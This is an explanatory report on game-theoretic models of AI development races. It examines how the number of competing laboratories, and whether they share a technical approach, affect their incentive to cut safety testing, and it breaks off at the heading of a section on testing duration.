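# Multiple technical approaches and safety in AI development races

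## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In an AI development race, companies, laboratories or states compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Safety work takes time and computing power, so a competitor can finish sooner by doing less of it, which gives each one a reason to do less than it would alone. Researchers who model these races have mostly studied how this incentive changes with the number of competitors or with what competitors know about one another. They have paid far less attention to whether teams skip more precautions when everyone follows the same technical approach or when several approaches are available.

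AI laboratories are under commercial pressure to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, which the leading laboratories can earn back only by outpacing their competitors. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those laboratories, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so increase the dangers of AI.

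In one imagined AI race, four laboratories all train large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, using nearly the same methods and chips. Their engineers read the same papers and have often worked at one another's laboratories. Each laboratory expects to reach the goal within a few months of the others. In a second imagined race, the four laboratories have little in common. One enlarges a language model, another trains software by trial and error in a simulated world, a third copies the wiring of an animal brain, and the last writes rules of reasoning by hand. Nobody knows which of these approaches will work, and guesses about when range from next year to never. All eight laboratories have set aside three months to test their finished systems for dangerous behaviour, and all could make do with two. Which group has the stronger reason to drop the third month?

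### Two intuitions that pull apart

Someone who worries more about the varied group would start with which laboratories can still win. When all four follow the same approach, the others can hardly overtake the leader. A second approach removes that security, because a laboratory that is behind on one may finish first with the other. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) makes a similar argument about patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the first to make it wins the patent. In the paper's simplest model, a tiny head start is enough to make the rival give up, because the rival cannot overtake the leader in accumulated know-how. When the model lets a laggard jump ahead, for instance by making a preliminary breakthrough first, both firms may keep competing.

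More competitors could then mean more haste. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra laboratories make each one race harder, provided that the number of laboratories does not itself change how much danger the industry creates at a given pace. But Polborn (2025), using a different model, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that danger appears as soon as there are two competitors and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. All these results concern the number of laboratories, which is four in both of the cases above, so they bear on approaches only to the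 extent that variety keeps more of the four in the race.

The worry about the look-alikes depends on the race being close. Saving a month matters far more to a laboratory that expects to lose by two weeks than to one that expects to lose by two years. Suppose each of the four laboratories is equally likely to finish at any time within some window, independently of the others, and only one of them saves a month. Its chance of finishing first rises from 25% to about 50% if the window is four months wide, but only to about 29% if the window is two years wide. (When the month is a fraction *d* of the window, the gain is *d* − *d*⁴/4.) Luck that speeds up or delays all four together, such as a shortage of chips they all use, shifts the whole window without changing the order in which they finish. This calculation is this report's own extension, not a published result, but it is broadly consistent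 with the patent-race model, in which Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms compete hard when they are nearly level and those behind drop out when one is far enough ahead.

Neither intuition always holds. A laboratory that has fallen behind may cut corners out of desperation, whether or not the race is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who trailed in a two-player game chose unsafe development more often. Similarity also does not always produce a tight contest. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capability. Because all the laboratories then work from the same frontier, none can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. The similar laboratories in the opening case face quite different incentives, because each is secretly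 trying the same thing instead of sharing its findings.

The two intuitions concern different parts of the same decision. A team that shortens its testing is more likely to win, but its system is also more likely to go badly wrong if the team wins. Wider gaps between finishing dates reduce how much shorter testing improves a team's chance of winning. More serious contenders make the added risk matter less to each team, because a team faces that risk only if it wins, and it will probably lose. A variety of approaches can have both effects, so the answer depends on their relative sizes, which intuition alone cannot determine.

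### The terms

A *team* is one competitor in the race, whether a company, a laboratory or a state. Two universities that pool their work and share the credit are one team. An *approach* is a way of trying to reach the goal, and one or more teams may follow it. If two vaccine makers use messenger RNA and another uses a weakened virus, there are three teams and two approaches. Either number can change without the other. For example, a new firm may copy an existing method, or an old firm may abandon a shared method for a new one.

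A *safety cut* is a precaution that a team drops or shortens to gain speed or capability, such as the third month of testing. An AI developer's precautions include safeguards against misuse, tests of those safeguards, careful training, ways to see what a model is doing internally, and a readiness to hold the model back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a simple model of the choice, in which a safe team spends extra resources on precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe team saves those resources and moves faster.

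Suppose all four look-alike laboratories drop the third month of testing. Each again has a one-in-four chance of winning, but with a less tested system, so they would all prefer to return to three months together. A laboratory that returned alone would see its chance fall from 25% to about 8%, on the four-month window used above. If winning matters enough to outweigh the added danger, none of them will return alone. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own choice, and it need not be a good outcome even for the teams.

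The strength of this pull depends on the prize. Under a *winner-take-all* scheme, only the first or best team earns anything. For example, one drug company gets the patent, and a rival with the same molecule a week later gets nothing. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) base most of their analysis in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* on this assumption, but they call it an idealisation. In real markets the runner-up usually earns something, though disproportionately little.

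*Pre-emption* means being beaten to the goal by a rival while still working or testing. A scientist who spends another six months checking a result risks this. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models the scientist's choice. Researchers have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before they publish it and establish priority. An AI laboratory faces the same choice when it decides how long to keep testing. Economists also use the word for a head start that persuades rivals to give up.

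*Correlation of approaches* is the extent to which teams succeed or fail together because they are trying similar things. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50% chance of success. How often both succeed, or neither does, also depends on this correlation. If both rely on the same untested idea, they may succeed or fail together every time. If they rely on unrelated ideas, one laboratory's result doesn't help predict the other's. Dasgupta and Maskin give a general formula for the cases in between. The table applies it at 50% and adds the opposite extreme at the bottom.

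| How the two laboratories' results are related | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Correlation of one half | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Perfectly opposed | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The bottom row describes a plausible case. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a problem in basic science sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. If there are two possible approaches and two laboratories choose different ones, they cannot both be right.

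Correlation in this sense concerns whether teams succeed, but a race also depends on when they succeed. Two laboratories that always succeed together may still finish years apart if one started late or has a tenth of the computers. A close finish requires similar approaches and similar progress on them.

### Technical risk and hazard

The word "risk" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. *Technical risk* is uncertainty about whether, or how well, an approach will work. *Hazard* is the chance that a finished system harms other people. A mathematician who tries an untested method on a famous conjecture takes a high technical risk, because the years of work will probably come to nothing, but endangers nobody. A technician who grows a deadly virus by a standard procedure takes almost no technical risk, because the procedure nearly always works, but creates a large hazard.

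Most economic papers on "risky" research concern only technical risk. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, under certain conditions, competing firms choose research projects that are excessively risky. In their example, one firm has a project whose result will have a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. Its rival can choose a project of the same kind or one whose quality will fall between 3 and 6. The average is 4.5 either way. The wider spread gives the rival a chance of beating even the best result the first firm could get. This hurts the first firm, and the occasions when the rival does very badly only partly make up for it. Competition produces too much of this gambling from society's point of view, but the only party harmed is a competitor, and the worst outcome is a poor invention.

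This result does not prove that competition leads to dangerous products, because a firm could choose the most speculative project available and then test the product for ten years.

The confusion can also make an arrangement look safer than it is. Spreading effort over independent approaches lowers the technical risk for society as a whole. In the table, the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds rises from 50% under perfect correlation to 75% under independence. But this can also raise the chance of disaster. Suppose that every finished system carries a 10% chance of disaster and that the world uses only the first system to arrive. The overall chance of disaster is then 5% with perfectly correlated laboratories and 7.5% with independent ones, because independent laboratories are more likely to produce a finished system. (This too is a worked extension.) Diversity may still be worthwhile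 if success is valuable enough or if variety leads teams to test more carefully, but those claims need their own arguments.

Some recent models include hazard but no technical risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm chooses to stop, so progress is certain. The random event is a disaster that would permanently end every firm's profits, and it never becomes less likely as the frontier advances. The term "hazard rate" can also cause confusion because its meaning varies between models. In the patent-race model of 1983, it is the chance per unit of time that a firm makes its discovery, so a higher rate is better for the firm. In Gan, it is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and a rate of 1% a month means a probability of about 11% over a year.

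### Where the two literatures come from

The economics of patent races took shape around 1980, in papers by Glenn Loury, by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. These economists asked whether more competition leads to more research and faster invention, and they modeled firms that chose only how much to invest. In most of these models, a firm's past work had no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm could pull ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues objected that such a contest is hardly a race, and they modeled firms that gain experience and can lead or trail. Dasgupta and Maskin then let firms choose which projects to try, which raised the question of whether rivals pick projects that are too similar.

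Formal models of AI races began in 2013 with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams give up safety to get ahead. *To regulate or not* later modeled a race of many rounds, with a small prize in each and a large one at the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as a contest between two identical players who would share in any catastrophe. By 2026, economists from the older field of research races had also begun modeling AI races. They included Drew Fudenberg, who had published a paper on patent races more than forty years earlier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say their model differs from earlier models of research races because research creates a danger of disaster that all the firms share.

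The borrowing has so far left out the choice of approach. In Gan's model, laboratories choose what share of their computing power goes into research. Firms choose how fast to advance in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and when to stop in *Racing to Ruin*. None of these models lets a competitor try a different approach from its rival's. Dasgupta and Maskin's model does, but the inventions in it cannot harm anyone. Few published models join the two lines of work, so some of the steps needed to connect approaches with safety have no published source. This report labels each of those steps "worked extension".

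## The basic race model and the number of teams

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues expresses the trade-off between winning and safety as a short formula, which shows what changes when more teams join the race. Several later papers extend the model or object to one of its assumptions.

### The set-up

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a number between 0 and *μ* that measures how good the team is at building the system. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability independently at random, with every value in the range equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 1 (every precaution) to 0 (none). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

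Suppose one team has capability 0.7 and safety 0.9, while its rival has capability 0.5 and safety 0.6. Their scores are −0.2 and −0.1, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

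*μ* determines how much skipping precautions matters relative to capability. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 1, that point makes up the whole difference between the least and most capable teams possible. If *μ* is 5, it makes up only a fifth of the difference, and capability mostly decides the race.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they pick the same safety level and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that level, Armstrong and colleagues ask what one team would gain and lose by reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

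The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished just behind its best rival. The chance that the team's capability lies within ε below that rival is ε/*μ*, wherever the rival stands. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the team expects *s* from its own victory and *s*(1 − *e*) from a rival's. The gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/*μ*.

The loss is ε/*n*. The cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the loss and stop when the two are equal:

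*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The number of teams affects only the loss from cutting safety. Suppose two teams both have a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its system works, so it succeeds 25% of the time. If one of them drops to 0.4, it wins 59.5% of the time but succeeds only 23.8% of the time, so it is better off staying at 0.5. With five teams at 0.5, each succeeds 10% of the time. One that drops to 0.4 raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 30% and succeeds 12% of the time, so it cuts safety. The cut adds about ten percentage points to the chance of winning in both races, but a team with four rivals was less likely to win at 0.5, so it loses less by making its system less likely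 to work.

All the teams end up worse off in equilibrium than if they all took every precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff that reduces to *s*/*n* at full enmity. With five teams, that payoff is 0.2 if they all take every precaution and 0.04 in equilibrium.

If ability matters enough or enmity is low enough, extra teams do no harm at first, because every team takes full precautions as long as *n* is no larger than *μ*/*e*. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the danger begins with the eleventh team. Adding teams increases the danger only once *n* exceeds *μ*/*e*, although Armstrong and colleagues write that it always does in this case.

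### When teams know where they stand

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can adjust its safety to its prospects. A strong team will probably win anyway, so a cut mostly endangers victories it would have had. A weak team rarely wins and has little to lose. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

The most capable team still wins every time, because weaker teams never cut safety enough to overtake it. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula for a team's safety level becomes *x*/*n*. The best of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety level is 1/3. The best of five has a higher average capability, 5/6, but dividing by five gives an average safety level of 1/6. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

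If everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and *s* the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Adding teams narrows the average gap, which makes the leader less careful. With *μ* = 1, the average gap is 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, and at full enmity the risk is again 67% and 83%.

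The table gives the risk of disaster for these values and for a race in which ability matters more and enmity is lower.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

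In the middle row on the right, five teams are safer than two. At these values, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is below 1.5 in a two-team race or below 3 in a five-team race, so each team is more likely to cut safety when there are five. But the most capable team wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of this is 9% for two teams (0.3²) and about 7.8% for five (0.6⁵). When every team is below it, the best of five tends to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, and so more careful. The average risk of disaster is then one in three with two teams and one in six with five. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

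This exception arises only when ability matters a great deal in the race. Under the model's formulas, five teams are safer than two only if *μ* exceeds about 3.8 when *e* = 0.5, or about 7.3 at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and the two halves would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

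The race in the model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, a result the authors found surprising. Which of the other two cases is safer can vary. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute the danger of public information to the rule that even the smallest lead wins the race, in a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their two-team model, a lead improves a team's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If small leads make little difference, publishing capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

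### How far the result depends on a ceiling

The finding that more teams mean more danger also depends on how capability is distributed. No team's capability can exceed *μ*, so with more teams, the best ones are closer together just below this ceiling. If capability instead has no ceiling and follows an exponential distribution, most teams are mediocre and a few are far ahead. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up is then the same with fifty teams as with two, and the number of teams has no effect on the risk when teams know either nothing or everything.

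In a worked extension of the model with exponentially distributed capability, the safety level without information is *m*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, for any number of teams, where *m* is the average capability. An extra team reduces the expected loss from cutting safety, because each team wins less often. It also reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion, because the best rival is more likely to be out of reach. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss which capability distribution is more realistic. This matters for policies that aim to reduce the number of teams, since in the exponential case merging two teams does not improve safety unless it also reduces enmity.

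### A race without approaches

A more basic limitation is that the model doesn't account for which technical approach each team uses. Teams that share an approach should tend to do well or badly together, but Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently. The risk in their model is therefore the same whether five teams share one approach or each use a different one. Similarity can matter a good deal in other models. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that two firms are more likely to release AI too early when the safety of their technologies is more closely correlated.

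Armstrong and colleagues mention approaches twice. They defend the case in which teams know nothing by pointing out that organisations know what resources they have, but not how hard AI is or which routes are most likely to lead to it. Uncertainty about approaches is thus their reason for taking this case, the safest of their three, seriously. But if all the teams were betting on the same uncertain route, they would share a source of uncertainty that independent draws cannot represent.

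They also suggest that it might be best to "direct research into approaches where there is little return to risk-taking", which in the model means choosing an approach with a high *μ*. For example, five fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities face an 80% risk of disaster at *μ* = 1 and none at *μ* = 5, whereas removing three of the five teams at *μ* = 1 only lowers the risk to 50%. But every team in a given race has the same *μ*, so the model cannot describe a race in which some teams adopt a safer approach and others keep the old one.

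Emery and colleagues mention different approaches to improving algorithms as one reason a slightly stronger team may still lose. Their model represents this as chance in who wins, and neither team can choose its approach.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, new teams join without taking anything from existing ones, and the only penalty for taking precautions is a lower score. In practice, AI developers compete for the same chips and engineers. In a May 2026 working paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

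Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Breaking up a large laboratory would therefore increase the danger, even if its successors had the same total chips and staff.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Coauthor Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing it may as well join in and hope to win.

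The same critical number determines whether extra resources reduce the danger. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger if only a few developers remained. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest.

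Other policies can also help in some circumstances in the model. A firm that convincingly commits itself to slower, safer development should lead its rivals to slow down. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms and offer a safer route to AGI. Although such a project adds a competitor, it can still reduce the danger because its aims differ from those of the other competitors. Firms in this model choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety, but not which technical approach to spend them on.

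Gan tests a different case, in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power. In an illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. For these figures, Gan holds fixed the danger that the whole industry poses at a given pace. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the reward for racing peaks at three laboratories, and each may do less research as more join. Total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more sources of danger.

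Gan is also more doubtful that one laboratory's restraint will spread. When laboratories are evenly matched and one slows down a little, its rivals follow only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway. Otherwise they speed up. Any prize is large enough with two laboratories, but it must be more than three times what every laboratory keeps with three, and more than eight times with four. On this account, extra competitors add to the pressure to race and also make it harder for one cautious laboratory to relieve that pressure.

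### When more teams mean less danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the contrary result that competitors beyond the second reduce recklessness. Each player in the model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a looser system is stronger in the competition. If any player goes past a hidden limit, a catastrophe destroys everyone. A player that is more cautious than its loosest rival can gain strength without adding danger by loosening its restrictions to match that rival's, so in equilibrium all the players are equally loose.

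A small loosening of safety standards noticeably improves a player's odds of winning when there are two players, but the benefit shrinks as more join. In Polborn's formula, the benefit is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, which falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five. The expected harm to the player hardly changes, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it destroys. In one worked example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and strength has a moderate influence on who wins. The probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. If strength has ten times as much influence, these probabilities rise to 42% and 32%.

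These numbers describe the safest equilibrium. There is always also an equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, because one player's caution achieves nothing while the others are reckless. The result is guaranteed only if no player values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe, which Polborn considers a mild assumption.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, a team's cuts to safety are dangerous only if that team wins, so extra rivals lower both its chance of winning and the risk it takes by cutting safety. In Polborn's model, the least safe system can destroy everyone even if it loses the competition, so a player's cuts are still dangerous when it is unlikely to win. The 2013 model is the better guide if the main fear is one dominant system going wrong, and in that case fewer teams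 are usually safer. Polborn's model fits better if several companies will release powerful systems and any of them could be disastrous.

Polborn's reassuring result also needs all the players to develop variants of the same technology, with the same hidden limit. If one system stays below the limit, every equally restricted system does too, so an extra player adds no danger of its own. Teams following different approaches might each have a separate limit. Five equally loose systems would then be five chances of catastrophe instead of one, and the total risk could rise even if each player became more careful. (This is a worked extension.)

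In both models, the players choose once and at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call the 2013 model static and note that its teams cannot watch one another and respond. In their own model, each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops. Neither continues past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will too. They add that the argument extends to more than two firms, since each firm that stops can expect all the others to follow. Adding firms therefore need not prevent a general halt, provided that they can all see what the others are doing. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, even two may race until a disaster occurs.

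## How similar approaches change the reward for cutting safety

The results of the 2013 race model change considerably if teams that share an approach do well or badly together. The calculations below that assume this are extensions of published models.

### Close contests

A small safety cut matters only in a near-tie, and economists had worked out what near-ties do to effort long before the 2013 model. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers whose output is the sum of effort and luck. The one with the higher output earns *W*₁ and the other earns *W*₂, however small the difference between them. Each works harder until the cost of a little more effort equals

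(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0),

where *g*(0) measures how likely luck is to leave the two almost level. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π), so doubling the spread of luck halves the reward for a little extra effort. An employer would see this as a drawback. In an AI race, where a team gets ahead by skipping tests, it protects everyone.

The principle holds in contests of any size. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) describe near-ties as the source of incentives, because a small improvement changes someone's rank only when the contest is close. They also note that stretching out the distribution of luck can make effort arbitrarily low. To guarantee lower effort, the distribution has to widen throughout, so that the gap between any two percentiles grows. A larger variance alone is not enough. For example, an occasional freak breakthrough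 adds a lot of variance but leaves most contests as close as before.

Luck that affects all competitors equally doesn't change their ranking. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) showed that this can make contests useful to employers: if a large enough common shock affects all the workers, paying them by rank works better than paying each one separately for output. The same fact is bad for AI safety. Four laboratories may be very unsure whether their shared method will work, but that uncertainty doesn't affect their ranking, so it gives none of them a reason to be careful.

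To put numbers on this, take the case in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Let a team's capability be the sum of two parts: one that depends on the approach and is the same for both teams, and one of its own, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width *w*. The shared part cancels when the two teams are compared. If both have safety level *s* and one reduces it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*w*. As in the original model, winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the cut costs ε/2 because the team would have won half the time anyway. Setting *se*/*w* equal to 1/2 gives

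*s* = *w*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *w* = 1, this is the original result for two teams. Narrower ranges (smaller *w*) are more dangerous because a team that cuts safety by a given amount overtakes its rival more often. If both teams start level and one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51% when *w* is 1, but to 59.5% when *w* is 0.1.

The table expresses *w* as a correlation between the two teams' capabilities. It keeps the overall uncertainty about each team the same in every row and changes only the portion they share. Under that assumption, *w* is the square root of one minus the correlation.

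| Correlation of the two teams' capabilities | Range of independent luck (*w*) | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 65% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 95% | 90% |

At full enmity, a correlation of one half adds 15 percentage points to the risk. The risk reaches 95% only when the teams are nearly identical in everything that affects their progress. Lower enmity reduces the risk a lot when the teams differ, but hardly at all when they are nearly identical.

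These safety levels are an equilibrium because neither team can gain by changing its own level, whether by a little or a lot. With *w* = 0.1 and *e* = 1, both teams have a safety level of 0.05. A team that cuts its level to zero wins 87.5% of the time, but its system never works. A team that raises its level to 0.15 or more never wins. Large changes had to be checked because Lazear and Rosen warn that a promotion contest with too little luck may have no equilibrium.

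The same argument with *n* teams gives *s* = *w*/(*en*), so halving the independent luck reduces safety as much as doubling the number of teams. Variety widens *w* but may also keep more teams in contention, which is why the two intuitions in the opening example disagree. In this model, variety improves safety only if it increases *w* by a larger factor than it increases the number of serious contenders. Suppose that a shared approach leaves two serious contenders with *w* = 0.5, and that separate approaches would leave four with *w* = 1. The safety level at full enmity (*e* = 1) is 0.25 in both cases.

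A smooth range of luck leaves out the possibility that one approach turns out far better than another, which gives different approaches another way to reduce risk. Suppose each approach is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong one gives a lead over a weak one that the rival can't close even by dropping every precaution. Each team also has its own luck, with *w* = 0.1. Two teams on the same approach are always in a close race, and at full enmity the risk is 95%. If they follow independent approaches, a team can take every precaution and still win whenever its approach is strong and its rival's is weak, which happens 25% of the time. At full enmity a team's payoff is its chance of winning with a system that works, so each team's equilibrium payoff is at least 25%. The two payoffs add up to the chance of avoiding disaster, which is therefore at least 50%, so the risk is at most 50%.

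Gan finds a similar effect in a model where laboratories compete to finish earlier. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If a head start counts half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three laboratories falls from 75% to 49%. If it counts twice as much, the probability rises to 81%, and the laboratories put as much computing power into research as the model allows. Gan's parameter for how much a head start counts reflects more than technical luck, since a head start also counts for less when customers can easily switch to a later product. The result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much a second approach would change the parameter.

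### Teams and approaches

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level at *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 equals its lead over the runner-up. The next table covers the case where the approach alone determines capability, so teams using the same approach are equally capable. The capabilities of different approaches are independent.

| Teams | Approaches | How the teams divide | Risk of disaster |
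|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Both on one | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | One on each | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | Two and one | 83% |
| 3 | 3 | One on each | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | Two and two | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | Three and one | 83% |
| 4 | 3 | Two, one and one | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | One on each | 80% |

If four teams split evenly between two approaches, two teams will always share the better one. They are level, so neither can spend effort on safety without falling behind, and having a second approach doesn't reduce the risk. If three teams share one approach and the fourth works alone, the lone team has the better approach half the time. Its average lead is then 1/3, so the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 1/6. The risk is therefore 100% with the even split and 83% with the uneven one, although both cases have four teams and two approaches. The difference comes from how close the leader's nearest rival is, which can vary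 even when the number of approaches is the same.

Adding a third team to two independent ones raises the risk from 67% to 75% if the newcomer brings its own approach, and to 83% if it copies an existing one. A new approach still raises the risk because the best two of three independent approaches are closer together, on average, than the only two in a two-team race. The table therefore gives no reason to recruit extra teams for variety, but it does suggest moving existing teams off crowded approaches.

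The 100% figure depends on exact ties and on a rule that any lead, however small, wins the race. If luck independently shifts each team on the same approach within a range of 0.1, the average gap between two of them is 0.033, and the risk falls only to 97%. Letting chance affect who wins makes a larger difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of the draft discussed earlier, uses a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, to set how much a lead improves a team's odds. A lead one-tenth as large as a team would gain by dropping every precaution gives it a 62% chance of winning when *m* = 5 and 73% when *m* = 10.

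In a worked extension of their model, two teams that know they are evenly matched choose a safety level of 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the risk of disaster is 60% for *m* = 5 and 80% for *m* = 10. So a shared approach does not necessarily make disaster certain, as long as something besides the approach and the precautions affects who wins. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues where capabilities are public, the danger is still highest when the two states are exactly matched.

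A shared approach can also make a race safer if one team is already well ahead for other reasons. Suppose one of two teams has better engineers or more chips, giving it a fixed advantage *d*. The gap between them is always *d* if they use the same approach, but with different approaches it may grow or close, depending on which approach happens to work better.

| Fixed advantage of one team (*d*) | Risk on a shared approach | Risk on separate approaches |
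|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 28% |

Separate approaches are safer until the advantage reaches about 0.56, slightly more than half of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Beyond that point the shared approach is safer, because it preserves a lead that a second approach might destroy. The same logic applies to the patent races described earlier, where a laggard that cannot jump ahead gives up. The look-alike laboratories in the opening example all expect to finish within a few months of one another, so they belong near the top of the table, while a field in which everyone copies one dominant laboratory would belong near the bottom.

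How much a large gap reduces risk also depends on how hostile the teams are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. When the rivals are moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. When the states are highly hostile, a laggard that is fairly close behind may deploy the risky technology, and the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the weaker team never wins and so never causes a disaster. That model therefore cannot capture this behavior, or the unsafe choices of trailing players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

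### How long to keep testing

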